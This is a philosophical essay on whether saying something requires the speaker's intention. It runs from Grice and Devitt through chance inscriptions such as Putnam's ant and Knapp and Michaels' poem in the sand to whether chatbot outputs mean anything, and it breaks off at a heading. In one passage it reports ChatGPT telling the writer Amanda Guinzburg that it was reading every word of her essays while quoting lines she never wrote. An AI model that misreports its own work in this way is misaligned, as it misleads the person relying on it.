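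In Stone and Stojnić's variant, Dr. X wants a nurse to give Mary, the patient in Room 9, her medication at six o'clock. His watch shows four, so he points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives the medication to Jane, at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. In their second case, Dr. X means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to the nurse, who carries out a test on a patient. Stone and Stojnić hold that in both cases Dr. X accidentally said something he didn't mean. They think that anyone who ties meaning too closely to intention must conclude that his words had no meaning, which would satisfy neither the doctor nor the nurse.

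The stopped watch is not much of a problem for intentionalists. Dr. X was wrong about the time, but he intended "in two hours" to mean two hours from when he spoke, and that is what it meant. His pointing at Room 9 raises the same issue as the picture of Agnew, because he intended to refer both to Mary and to the patient in that room.

I find the text message the least convincing of these examples. If a postman delivers a letter to the wrong house, the neighbour who opens it may reasonably think "the test" is a test of her own, but that doesn't make the letter about her test. Suppose Dr. X had sent his text to both the nurse and the child. If each reader's situation fixes what "the test" refers to, then one message is about both a medical procedure and a school exam. Stone and Stojnić could accept this, but what the message says would then depend on who reads it.

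The nurse's excuse also doesn't show that Dr. X said what the message expressed. The excuse would be just as good if a prankster had borrowed the doctor's phone and typed the message, and then Dr. X wouldn't have said anything. Stone and Stojnić partly anticipate this objection. They grant that the nurse is wrong about what Dr. X meant, but insist that she is right about what the sentence expressed. If so, the cases are better evidence that words can express something the speaker didn't intend than that the speaker said it.

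### What settles who "she" is?

Intentionalists have developed Kaplan's later view. Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer hold that intending to refer to someone by a word is a communicative intention of the kind Grice described. Jeffrey King adds that, roughly, "she" refers to Mary only if the speaker intends it to and an attentive, reasonable hearer who knew what speaker and hearer both take for granted could recognize that intention. No such hearer could work out that Dr. X had Mary in mind. So if his intention to refer to Mary is the relevant one, "she" refers to nobody and he hasn't said anything complete. If the relevant intention is to refer to the patient in Room 9, he has said something about Jane.

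Devitt, in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, argues that theories of language should drop intentions to refer altogether. His example is Stephen, who points to Grice and says, "He is great." Devitt has four objections to explaining this by Stephen's intention to refer to Grice:

- *It demands too much.* An intention to refer is a thought about referring, so Stephen would need the concept of reference. Three-year-olds refer to things, but there is evidence that children can't think about language in this way until later.
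- *It is incomplete.* We would still have to explain what makes Stephen's intention an intention about Grice and not about somebody else. Devitt thinks the answer is a causal connection between Grice and Stephen's thought, which goes back to someone's perceiving Grice.
- *It is redundant.* The same causal connection explains why the thought that Stephen is expressing, that Grice is great, is about Grice. Once we have that, the extra intention does no work.
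- *It is misleading.* If Stephen wrongly believes that Grice wrote *How To Do Things with Words*, there is an ordinary sense in which he intends to refer to its author. But he is talking about Grice, not Austin.

An intentionalist could answer the first objection by describing the intention in less demanding terms. A child who says "Doggy!" may just want her father to think about the dog, which doesn't require a concept of reference. The charge of redundancy is harder to answer. But Devitt still thinks that the speaker's state of mind determines whom Stephen refers to, so he is not a conventionalist. He denies only that this state is an intention to refer.

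Stojnić, Stone and Ernie Lepore think that rules of language determine what a pronoun refers to. On their account, a discourse ranks the people and things it might be about by prominence, and a pronoun refers to the highest-ranked one that fits its meaning. "She", for example, refers to the most prominent female. The way sentences are connected affects the ranking. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the poke was a result of the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence is describing two parallel events. They also argue that pointing follows conventions, which differ between languages, so a pointing gesture can affect a pronoun's reference by rule as well.

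It is tempting to explain the two readings by what a sensible speaker would intend. Stone and Stojnić reply with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this sentence odd and take the speaker to have used "her" of Reagan by mistake. Yet Thatcher is the only woman mentioned, and the sentence would make good sense if "her" referred to Thatcher. If hearers were simply looking for the most plausible intention, they would choose her. Stone and Stojnić report that the oddity remains even when the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher, and they conclude that a rule links the pronoun to the name in the parallel position. (Heavy stress on "her" removes the oddity, but they think that stress changes how the two halves are connected.)

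This is good evidence that intention can't simply override grammar, but weaker evidence that intention has no role. The sentence about Phil and Stanley has two readings, and the rules select a person only once it is settled whether the second half describes a result of the first or a parallel to it. An intentionalist will say that the speaker's intention settles this. Stone and Stojnić could appeal instead to the process that produced the sentence, as they do to explain which of two identical-sounding words someone has used.

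### Humpty Dumpty

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Humpty Dumpty tells Alice, "There's glory for you!" He explains that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument", and that his words mean whatever he chooses. Critics of intentionalism ask why he is wrong if intentions determine meaning.

The usual reply is that he can't intend Alice to grasp something he knows she can't work out, just as Anne couldn't sensibly use a sentence about keys to convey that ostriches don't fly. Devitt collects several versions of this principle. Schiffer held that a speaker can't intend to refer to a particular woman by "she" unless he expects his hearer to recognise which woman he is referring to. Grice once went further, holding that a person intends to do something only if he is sure he will do it. That is surely too strong, since people intend to give up smoking without being sure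 that they will. Devitt thinks there is no such constraint on intentions.

Even a sensible version of the principle rules out the intention only if Humpty Dumpty knows that other people don't use "glory" for a knock-down argument. A man who sincerely believes that everyone uses it that way expects Alice to understand him, so he can have the intention. But a Gricean can say, as Grice did of the little girl and the cake, that he means something he doesn't say. He means that there is a knock-down argument, but his words don't conventionally mean that. So the Humpty Dumpty problem threatens Grice's account of saying only where convention doesn't fully determine what is said, as may be the case with "she" and "that". King's requirement is designed for those cases.

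Conventionalists have the opposite problem, since their theory can seem to give speakers too little control. Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who draws a rooster and a frog and announces, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker." He meant to call the frog Ted but mixed up the words. They hold that Ted is nevertheless the rooster. That seems right about what his sentence expressed, but he may still be able to say, "No, Ted's the frog," and be correcting a mistake about his own invention.

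John Biro argued in 1979 that meaning must be independent of the speaker's intentions. His reason was that what a person says is our main evidence of what she intends, so we must be able to understand what she says before we know her intentions. Suppes (1986), in *The Primacy of Utterer's Meaning*, replies that evidence always depends on hypotheses. He thinks we have to make assumptions about what the speaker is trying to do even to hear sound waves as words. A simpler reply is that a speaker's intention could determine what she said even if her words are our only way of discovering that intention.

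### Does convention itself depend on communicative intentions?

If the conventions of English exist only because speakers have communicative intentions, then a conventionalist account of saying still depends indirectly on intentions. The standard account of convention comes from the American philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, the sexton of a Boston church arranged with Paul Revere in 1775 to hang one lantern in the tower if the British troops were coming by land and two if they were coming by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, as long as both men used it. People who face a problem like this repeatedly may settle into a regular solution. For Lewis, that solution is a convention if they keep to it because they expect others to do so, they prefer to keep to it as long as others do, some alternative would have worked, and all this is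 common knowledge among them.

Lewis argued that someone who signals by a convention will normally also have the communicative intentions that Grice's 1957 definition of meaning requires. The sexton wants Revere to believe that the troops are coming by sea. He expects Revere to recognise that he wants this, and to believe that the troops are coming by sea partly for that reason. On Lewis's account, conventions also need people with expectations and preferences about one another.

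Stone and Stojnić accept that, on this standard view, taking part in a convention requires intentional coordination. But they think a word has its conventional meaning as long as whatever produces it conforms to the convention. They also point out that philosophers disagree about whether human speakers intentionally follow the rules of their language. Few English speakers, for example, could state the rule about "her" in the sentence about Thatcher.

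Noam Chomsky argued in 1975 that people often use language properly without any intention towards an audience. Someone who writes research notes may mean exactly what he writes, and his sentences have their ordinary meaning, but he isn't trying to make anybody believe anything. Grice and Schiffer replied, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such people may be addressing their future selves or some possible audience. Devitt finds it implausible that everyone who muses aloud has such an audience in mind. He adds the case of a witty talker who is bored by small talk and doesn't intend his hearer to understand him, but looks forward to watching him miss the point. Devitt holds that to mean something is to express a thought, and that communicating the thought to somebody is only one way of expressing it.

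Suppes defends Grice against Chomsky by comparing language with other skills. In his example, Jones learns to shoot baskets so that he can play basketball, but comes to enjoy shooting alone in his backyard and keeps a daily score. The skill makes sense only because of the game, though Jones can use it without playing one. Suppes argues that communication is likewise the primary use of language, and that we can understand diaries and soliloquies as further uses of the same skill. He also thinks that language must have begun with a few individuals trying to communicate, and that words acquired stable meanings only slowly.

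This is a plausible account of why people have language, but the comparison supports Chomsky's point about individual utterances. Jones really is shooting baskets when he is alone in his backyard. By the same reasoning, the man writing research notes means something by them, even though he has no audience in mind.

Galen Strawson (2018), in *Language without communication intention*, challenges even the idea that a language needs communicators. He imagines a community of beings, the As, who think in what seems to be eighteenth-century English. From time to time they involuntarily utter their thoughts as sentences, and other As who hear them can't help understanding. One A comes in and utters "There are mushrooms at the foot of the hill," and another takes a basket towards the hill and comes back with mushrooms. Their children learn the language by hearing adults utter sentences about things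 nearby. But no A has ever tried to tell anyone anything, or even thought of doing so.

Suppose visiting linguists learn to speak with the As and then discover all this. Strawson doesn't think they should conclude that the As' utterances were meaningless. The As understand the sounds in the same way and regularly learn true things from one another as a result. He thinks this is enough for a language. He would not say the same of creatures that behaved exactly like the As but had no experiences, because he holds that such creatures wouldn't understand anything.

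His father, P. F. Strawson, had warned in 1969 against a "bogus arithmetic of concepts". People sometimes express beliefs without addressing an audience, but it doesn't follow that telling somebody something is just expressing a belief plus addressing an audience, or that we could understand expressing a belief on its own. Galen Strawson uses the story of the As to argue that we can. The story shows at most that such a language is possible, since he lets the As come into existence by chance or by divine decree and doesn't claim that human languages work this way. Even if he is right about their language, it is doubtful that the As perform acts of saying. He himself remarks that "say", applied to the As, is a verb of involuntary doing and not of action.

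### Two claims about intention

These arguments bear on two claims. The first is that each act of saying something requires an intention by the speaker, and the second is that the practice of speaking a language requires speakers who have intentions. The first implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first. Poker, for example, wouldn't exist if nobody ever intended to play it, but a player can check without intending to.

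Lewis's account of convention and Suppes's comparison with basketball support the claim about the practice, but neither shows that every utterance needs its own intention. The case of the As challenges the claim about the practice, at least if the intentions in question are communicative. Irony and slips of the tongue don't affect that claim, because the people involved belong to a community whose members usually mean what they say.

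Irony and slips count against the claim about individual acts if it requires the speaker to have a communicative intention that matches her words. They don't refute a weaker version, which requires only that she intend to say something. The ironist chose her words for their meaning, the quiz contestant was trying to say something about cats, and Dr. X was trying to give an instruction. A woman who mumbles "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in her sleep is a harder case. Her husband may tell her later that she said something about Madrid, but he won't think she was telling him what the capital of Spain is. If English speakers' practice is enough to give her words their meaning, she uttered a true sentence. Whether she said that Madrid is the capital depends on whether saying also requires her to be doing something with the words.

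## If wind or falling stones formed a sentence, would anything be said?

The woman who mumbles "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in her sleep has at least learned English. The wind hasn't learned anything, so marks that it leaves by chance look like a cleaner test of whether saying something requires an intention. Suppose that stones roll down a hillside and come to rest in the shape of the same sentence. A follower of Grice can argue as follows:

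1. The rockfall leaves marks in the shape of a sentence.
2. Nobody has said anything.
3. The only thing missing is an intention.
4. So saying something requires an intention.

The third step is false, although hardly anybody disputes the second and the argument doesn't seem to need a theory of meaning. A teacher who writes the same sentence on a blackboard intends to tell her class something, but her sentence differs from the stones in other ways too. She learned the name "Madrid" from people whose use of it goes back, through other people, to the city. Her sentence has a function in the lesson, and if it is false, her pupils can complain to her. She would also have written something else if Barcelona were the capital, whereas the stones would have rolled to the same places. The lack of any of these might explain why the rockfall says nothing.

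Even if an intention were the only thing missing, it wouldn't follow that saying something always requires one. A torch may fail to light only because it has no battery, yet other torches run on a hand crank. Perhaps something other than an intention could also make producing a sentence count as saying something, as the teacher's intention does.

An intentionalist can reply that the other things are missing *because* the intention is missing. Writing about literary criticism in *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, Jensen Suther argues that a man who intends to tell a joke must have some idea of what counts as a joke among the people around him, and that without that practice he has only an intention to utter words. Likewise, nobody can intend to say in English that Madrid is the capital without some connection to English, so we can't give the rockfall the right intention without changing anything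 else. But the other things don't obviously depend on the intention. A machine can output words that have a long history and a clear function when nobody intends anything by that particular output. Such machines are therefore a better test of the third step than wind and stones.

### Putnam's ant

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known case of this sort in 1981, in *Reason, Truth and History*. An ant crawls across a patch of sand, and its track happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expected most people to deny that the ant had depicted Churchill, because it had never seen him or a picture of him and had no intention of depicting him. He likewise thought that the letters "WINSTON CHURCHILL", which refer to Churchill in almost any book, wouldn't refer to him if an ant had traced them by accident.

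The ant's track, too, seems to fail to depict Churchill because nobody intended it to, but Putnam took the explanation further. An artist who intends to depict Churchill must already be able to think about him, and we would then have to explain what makes her thought about him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* presents the ant as a reason to accept a "causal constraint", which holds that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. The ant's track has no such connection to Churchill. Putnam's explanation of the track therefore differs from the explanation of the stones in the argument from chance inscriptions.

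Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt the case to sentences. At a picnic, you notice that ants in the sand have formed a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Just then, you get a text message with the same words from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that Luke has still said something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything.

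Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that "Peano" in Luke's message refers to Peano because Luke's use of the name descends from earlier uses that lead back to the man. The ants' pattern has no such history. Luke's knowledge of Peano doesn't explain the difference, because in their story he has read only one sentence about Peano, this false one, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

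That account convincingly explains why Luke's word refers to Peano and not to Gödel. It less clearly explains why Luke *said* something, since he was also trying to tell a friend about a theorem. A name's history of use may determine what it refers to without being enough for someone to say something with it.

### A poem left by the waves

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels drew a much stronger conclusion from a similar case in their article *Against Theory* (1982). A walker on a beach finds marks in the sand that spell the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal". She may read it without thinking about who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first. Now she needs an explanation. Perhaps the sea is alive, or Wordsworth's ghost is at work in it, or the marks are an accident. Knapp and Michaels think that if she decides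 they are an accident, she'll also decide that they only resemble words. Then a submarine surfaces offshore, and scientists climb out and cheer because their experiment has worked. The walker changes her mind again, because she now has evidence of an author.

Bewes explains in *What if?* that, for Knapp and Michaels, either the marks are meaningless or "some agent capable of intentions" is responsible for them. They held that a text's meaning and its author's intention are the same thing. Their article, "Against Theory," provoked so many replies that the University of Chicago Press collected the debate in a book of the same name (1985).

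Grice doesn't need so strong a claim. He distinguished sentence meaning from speaker meaning, so he can accept that the marks are English words and deny only that anybody has said anything with them. Slips of the tongue would also be hard to explain if meaning and intention were identical. The quiz contestant's sentence about rats would then mean something true about cats, and it would be unclear what he got wrong.

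Knapp and Michaels rely on the walker's change of mind, but she gives up only some of her questions when she decides that the poem is an accident. She will no longer ask who the woman in the poem is, since nobody used "she" to refer to anyone, or why the poet chose the word "thing". She can still translate the lines into French and tell that the second stanza describes somebody who neither hears nor sees. This suggests a weaker conclusion than theirs, that the marks are words which nobody has used.

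The weaker conclusion also has a problem, because a shape alone doesn't determine which word it is. If the wind leaves only the letters "Gift", nothing about the grooves or how they formed makes them the English word for a present rather than the German word for poison. A longer pattern such as the Madrid sentence fits only one familiar language, but still nothing makes it a sentence *of* that language. A defender of the weaker conclusion can say that the pattern is a true sentence relative to English and not a sentence at all relative to German. But this gives no reason to read the pattern as English, which a use of it would supply.

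The disagreement here is partly about what "word" means. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that philosophers sometimes use it in a sense in which the speaker's intention helps determine which word has occurred. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves use it for any concrete string of symbols, meaningless or not. The grooves contain words only in this second sense, but in either sense nobody has said that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

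Another reason to be careful with the walker's reactions is that it is difficult to judge how the marks would strike us if we truly believed they were an accident. A device that picked thirty characters at random from the alphabet and a space would print the Madrid sentence about once in 10^43 attempts, and a stanza is far less likely. Anyone who really found a poem on a beach would be right to think a person had put it there, and it is hard to set that knowledge aside when we imagine the case.

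### Changing one feature at a time

A person can say something with marks that came about by accident. Suppose two friends on the hillside are arguing about the capital of Spain, and one of them silently points to the stones, as a tourist points to a line in a phrasebook. On Grice's account, she means that Madrid is the capital, as long as she expects her friend to take her word for it and not to treat the rockfall as an authority. It seems right that she has told him so.

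If she makes the same gesture only to show her friend what a strange shape the stones have made, she hasn't told him anything about Madrid. The stones, the language and the person are the same in both cases, but her intention is different. This pair of cases comes much closer to isolating an intention than the original rockfall does. An opponent could still say that what counts is how her friend may reasonably take the gesture. But if he takes it the wrong way, she can explain what she was pointing out, and he would normally accept the correction.

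Suppose stones beside a farm track happen to spell "Bridge closed". The bridge really is closed, so the landowner leaves the stones there for drivers to read. Grice didn't count leaving broken china for someone to find as telling them what happened. But the china shows what happened whatever anyone intends, while the stones inform drivers only because drivers take them for someone's notice. The landowner is therefore closer to telling drivers something than the person who leaves the china is to telling whoever finds it.

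A driver who turned back from a safe bridge might still blame him for not clearing the stones away, even if he had never noticed them, just as she might blame him for leaving a fallen tree across the track. He would be responsible for the confusion without having said anything, so having someone to hold responsible is not enough for something to have been said.

A parrot in the teacher's classroom learns to repeat "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Unlike the stones' sentence, the parrot's comes from real uses of the name "Madrid". Still, few people would conclude that the parrot has said what the capital of Spain is. Austin denied that a monkey could utter the word "go", so he would have denied that the parrot utters words at all. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that reference requires the right kind of causal link to earlier uses, and they allow that using a word to refer may also require some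 ability to draw inferences from it. The parrot can't infer from its sentence that Spain has a capital.

Bajohr (2024), in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, describes a program that Theo Lutz ran on a Zuse Z22 computer in Stuttgart in 1959. It randomly combined words from Kafka's novel *The Castle* into sentences such as "Not every castle is old." Chance played a smaller part here than on the beach, because the words came from a novel and Lutz had supplied the patterns for combining them. Lutz's teacher, the philosopher Max Bense, held that such texts mean something only by accident and only for a human reader.

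In 1960 Lutz published a Christmas poem, generated in the same way, in a youth magazine under the name "electronus" and without explanation. One reader wrote in to complain about modern poets, and another was pleased to see something modern. A third didn't understand the poem but felt that there was something behind it. Only one recognised it as the work of a computer. Bajohr concludes that readers expect an unknown text to come from a human being who wants to say something. This supports Knapp and Michaels's view that readers assume an author, but it doesn't show that the words would mean nothing without one. Lutz also did something with the poem when he sent it to the magazine, much like the woman who pointed to the stones.

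The hardest case is a machine that everyone has forgotten. Engineers connected a printer at a small station to the railway's signals and timetable, and the company later closed the ticket office. The printer still produces lines like "The next train leaves at 16:10", and the train does leave at 16:10. The engineers died before anyone drew up the present timetable, and no living person intends anything by the line. Yet the line has a function and a history of use, and it depends on the facts. If the train left at 16:20, the machine would have made an error, whereas fallen stones that spelled "Madrid is the capital of Portugal" would not have.

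We naturally call the printed sentence true. Grice could treat it like the traffic light and appeal to the intentions of the engineers who set up the machine, but those intentions were about the whole arrangement, not this sentence. Whether the engineers are still saying something through the machine is a question about speaking by proxy.

The table applies three accounts to these cases. Knapp and Michaels did not discuss most of the cases, so their column shows what seems to follow from their claim that meaning and intention are identical.

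| Case | Does anyone say it, for Grice? | Are there words, for Knapp and Michaels? | Does the history of the words connect them to the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones that nobody has noticed | No | No | No |
| A passer-by points to them to tell a friend something | Yes, the passer-by | Yes, as her words | Yes, through her use |
| A landowner leaves them as a sign | Yes, if leaving them counts as an utterance | Yes, as his words | Yes, through his use |
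| A parrot repeats a phrase | No | No | Perhaps, but its link to earlier uses may be of the wrong kind |
| A program combines words at random | No, unless someone puts the result to use | No, unless someone puts the result to use | For the single words, perhaps |
| A forgotten machine prints true train times | Nobody on this occasion | Only if the engineers' intentions extend to this line | Probably |

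The shape of a sentence is plainly not enough for saying something. The parrot case makes it very doubtful that a history of use is enough, and the two versions of the pointing gesture show that a speaker's intention can make the difference by itself. None of the cases shows that the speaker must have the kind of intention Grice described, which includes aims about what an audience will recognise. Someone who thinks a speaker need only use words for their meaning will agree with Grice about the wind, the parrot and the random program, as will someone who thinks they lack understanding or the ability to commit themselves to a claim. The cases also don't rule out that history, function, dependence on the facts and an answerable party would together be enough. The forgotten machine has most of these, and people are much less certain whether it says anything.

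### From the beach to the chatbot

In June 2023 *Critical Inquiry*, the journal that had published *Against Theory*, returned to it in an online forum called *Again Theory*, introduced by Matthew Kirschenbaum. The forum's subtitle refers to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argues that language models string words together without any communicative intention. According to *Presence in Language Learning Models* (Katz, 2023), Knapp and Michaels's position implies that the output of ChatGPT and similar systems isn't really text, and that people who take it to mean something are deluded, though perhaps harmlessly.

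This treats the chatbot like the wave, but a chatbot's words come from an enormous body of human writing, and engineers train it to answer questions. It is much more like the parrot and the forgotten machine. Knapp and Michaels can reply that none of this matters if nobody intends the output. That reply assumes the wave's marks say nothing because nobody intended them, but the beach example can't establish this because so much else was missing there too.

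Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, thinks that language models support the other side of the old debate. Twentieth-century theorists such as Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault treated language as a collective system that shapes what individuals can say. Engineers got computers to produce fluent text by imitating large collections of writing instead of individual minds, and Underwood takes this as support for a collective theory of meaning. He also distinguishes two sceptical positions. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* holds that words need intentions to ground their meaning, which presupposes that meaning and intention are two things, while Knapp and Michaels deny that they are.

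The success of the models is good evidence that a great deal of linguistic order can be found in texts without access to the writers' minds, but not that this order is enough for meaning. An intentionalist expects human writing to be orderly, since people wrote it to say things, and expects a good imitation to be orderly too. Underwood himself adds the complication that developers found a model works better as a chatbot if they train it to distinguish its own part of a conversation from the user's. He compares this to Foucault's "author-function", the role that an author's name plays in organising texts.

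Two other contributors alluded to the old example in their titles, Lisa Siraganian in "On Accidental and Parasitic Language" and Hannes Bajohr in "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". In a later article, Bajohr predicts that as readers encounter more machine-made text, they will first doubt where a text comes from and then stop asking. They would read it for its content and leave open whether anybody wrote it. If that happens, it will be evidence against the idea that nobody can read without assuming an author. Michaels could answer that such readers still treat the text *as if* someone had meant it, but that is weaker than the claim that a text has no meaning unless someone meant it.

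Michaels was still defending the thesis in December 2025, when he wrote that every critic who reads anything is in practice dealing with the author's intention. Bewes answers that intentions contribute to what a literary work means without determining it. He cites Toni Morrison's argument that the history of African Americans is legible in Poe and Hemingway, whatever those writers intended. This is a fair objection to the claim that meaning and intention are identical, but it doesn't cover marks that have no author.

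Bewes also observes that the notion of intention has broadened considerably. Michaels's ally Nicholas Brown says that intention needn't be an event in the artist's mind and can be the purposiveness of the work itself. But that definition can't exclude a poem left in the sand by a wave, because its internal order is exactly the same as that of Wordsworth's poem. To exclude it, intention must concern how the marks came to be there. If intention is only order within the text, a chatbot's well-organised answer may have it too.

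Other critics try to describe chatbots as neither authors nor accidents. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues that language models calculate meaning, and that what they calculate relates to our world in a fundamentally different way from human language, even where the two look alike.

Katz objects to starting from the wave poem because it confines the discussion to what kind of intention, if any, we can ascribe to a machine's text. He also notes that Knapp and Michaels's 1982 article constantly discusses what a text means but never what it *says*. He gives the example of a student who assembles academic-sounding phrases for an assignment. She intends to write an acceptable essay, and an experienced teacher may see better than she does what she was doing with each phrase. Although she has intentions, her words have a history, and she will get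 the mark for them, it can still be unclear whether she has said what her sentences say.

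## Do a model's words mean anything if it has no intentions?

Suppose language models have no communicative intentions. Then when Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", it doesn't intend the user to believe this, or to recognise any such intention. On Grice's account, Claude neither means nor says that Madrid is the capital. But the sentence might still be about Madrid and might still be true.

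Stone and Stojnić state the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

A good reason to keep the first claim is that people keep catching chatbots in falsehoods. The writer Amanda Guinzburg wanted ChatGPT's help in choosing essays, and she asked whether it was really reading them. It output that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that a critic can call this output false only if it had a content that could have been true. Someone who rejects the first claim can still complain that the output misled Guinzburg, but has to add that she supplied the misleading content herself.

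The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third claim, because they think ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent. If we grant the third claim, as this section does, we have to give up one of the other two.

### The bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the first claim. They begin with ambiguous words. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. They think that what Sita has said depends on which word she intended. Their best evidence is a variation in which Sita believes she is looking at the animal, but everyone else can see that it is sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If they are right,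 her intention determines what she said even when another interpretation is more natural.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers will take "she" to mean Maya. But if they know that Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on, they will probably take it to mean Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that if a model without intentions outputs these sentences, there is no fact about which woman "she" refers to.

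Their other example is "Malik is quite tall." Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, so the sentence is true if Sita is comparing him with other five-year-old boys and false if she is comparing him with people in general. They make an exception for outputs that get their standard of comparison from the user's prompt. This exception covers a lot, since nearly everything a chatbot outputs follows a prompt. If a user asks whether 130 cm is tall for a five-year-old boy and the chatbot outputs "Yes, that is quite tall," the standard comes from the question. An intentionalist can say that the user's intention set the standard, but then the output doesn't need an intention from the model.

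Hattiangadi and Schoubye also move too quickly from the claim that nothing settles who "she" is to the conclusion that the output is meaningless. "That goes back there" has its conventional meaning even when it doesn't express a complete proposition. So the glasses example shows at most that some of a model's outputs don't express a proposition.

### From some words to all words

The Madrid sentence has no pronoun and no "tall" in it, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument. They start from the fact that a written word is just a shape, which could mean anything in some possible language. Conventions give it the meaning it has in English, and those conventions could have been different. So a speaker has to latch on to one set of conventions rather than another. When Sita says "There is something in the boot," she may be talking about footwear, as a Canadian would be, or about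 the luggage space of a car, as a British speaker might be. They argue that her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking, and that every use of a word needs some attitude that plays this role. (The limit on what Humpty Dumpty could intend applies to her too, so in Toronto she can't use the sentence to talk about a car if she has no reason to think that her hearers will understand.)

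The attitude needn't be conscious. If Sita's thought about the animal leads her to utter "bat", she has what they call an implicit intention. This is much less than Grice required, because Sita needn't aim for her audience to recognise anything. So even on their view, a model's words could have meaning without Gricean intentions. To conclude that the words are meaningless, they also have to show that the model lacks these simpler attitudes.

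The general step doesn't follow from the ambiguous cases. Those cases show that something has to select among a form's several meanings, and that a human speaker's intention often does this, but not that only a speaker's intention can. "The next train leaves at 16:10" could mean anything in some possible language, but the line from the forgotten printer at the railway station is in English because engineers built the machine to print English for passengers who read it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the line depends on the engineers' intentions. But then other people's past intentions can give a present output its meaning, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye's opponents say about chatbots.

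Another difficulty is that the argument also applies to thoughts. Whatever state of Sita's brain corresponds to "bat" is, in itself, just a physical state, and something has to make it a thought about the animal. Devitt explained that Stephen's thought is about Grice because of a causal connection between them. If a causal connection can make a brain state about something without a further intention to interpret it, we need a reason why it couldn't do the same for a word.

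The general argument seems not to apply to some words, such as "and", because they don't refer to anything. On one theory, "and" means what it does because of the inferences people make with it, such as inferring "It is cold" from "It is cold and wet", and a model's output could conform to the same pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have this pattern too, if it gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, and that the pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only when the sentences being joined have contents of their own. That seems right, but it makes the meaning of "and" depend on the meanings of words like "Madrid". If those words have their usual meanings in a chatbot's output, the circuit gives no separate reason to doubt that "and" does too.

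### Which word was it?

On David Kaplan's view of words, a model without intentions doesn't even output words. Stone and Stojnić explain the view with the sentence "He noticed a weird racket in the closet." "Racket" could be either of two words with different histories. The word for the sports equipment goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the word for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. Kaplan held that which of them a person has uttered depends on which she intended to repeat, however it looks or sounds. If so, a model without intentions outputs neither word when it produces "racket," and "Madrid" on the screen is no more a word than the grooves in the sand.

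Stone and Stojnić reply that people sometimes utter words they don't intend to utter, as when someone who wants to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". They base their own account on psychologists' models of speech production, in which a speaker starts with a concept she wants to express. The concept activates an entry in her mental lexicon, where each word is linked to its meaning, grammar and pronunciation, and some of the activation spreads to related entries. The concept of a dog, for example, partly activates "cat" and "bone". The most active entry then triggers the stages that produce sound. Someone says "tennis bat" when the entry for "bat" is more active than the entry for "racket". Stone and Stojnić think the most active entry determines which word the speaker has uttered. It counts as an entry for that English word because she acquired it from other speakers, in a chain that leads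 back to whoever coined the word.

This account also explains the example of Sita and the bat. Sita selected the entry for the animal, so she uttered the word for the animal, whatever her hearers thought. The example therefore doesn't help us choose between intention and selection. In a slip, the speaker selects a different word from the one she intended, so slips can help us choose, and they support selection.

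Stone and Stojnić think that something similar to selection happens in language models. As a model learns to predict the words near "racket", words like "tennis" and "serve" push its internal representation of "racket" in one direction, and words like "din" and "banging" push it in another. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, in which Andy Coenen and colleagues found that the model's representations of a word formed separate clusters for its different senses. This counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whatever the word means. A model does start with a single vector for the word, but Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that current models then replace it with one that reflects the surrounding words.

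The clusters show that a model can distinguish two senses of a word, but not that either cluster is about bats or rackets. The study is also only indirect evidence about how a chatbot composes an answer, because BERT fills gaps in text and doesn't hold conversations.

Stone and Stojnić add a thought experiment about three chatbots that produce the same dialogue. Fast human workers write the first one's answers, a simple program stitches together the second one's from retrieved passages, and the third is a real chatbot. Users have the same experience with all three, and Stone and Stojnić count it in favour of their account that the dialogue has the same meaning in each case. But the users' experience can't be the main argument. A walker on the beach could have the same experience of grooves made by the wind and grooves drawn by a person, and Stone and Stojnić deny that the wind's grooves are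 words, so the difference must lie in the history of the words.

### Names with a history

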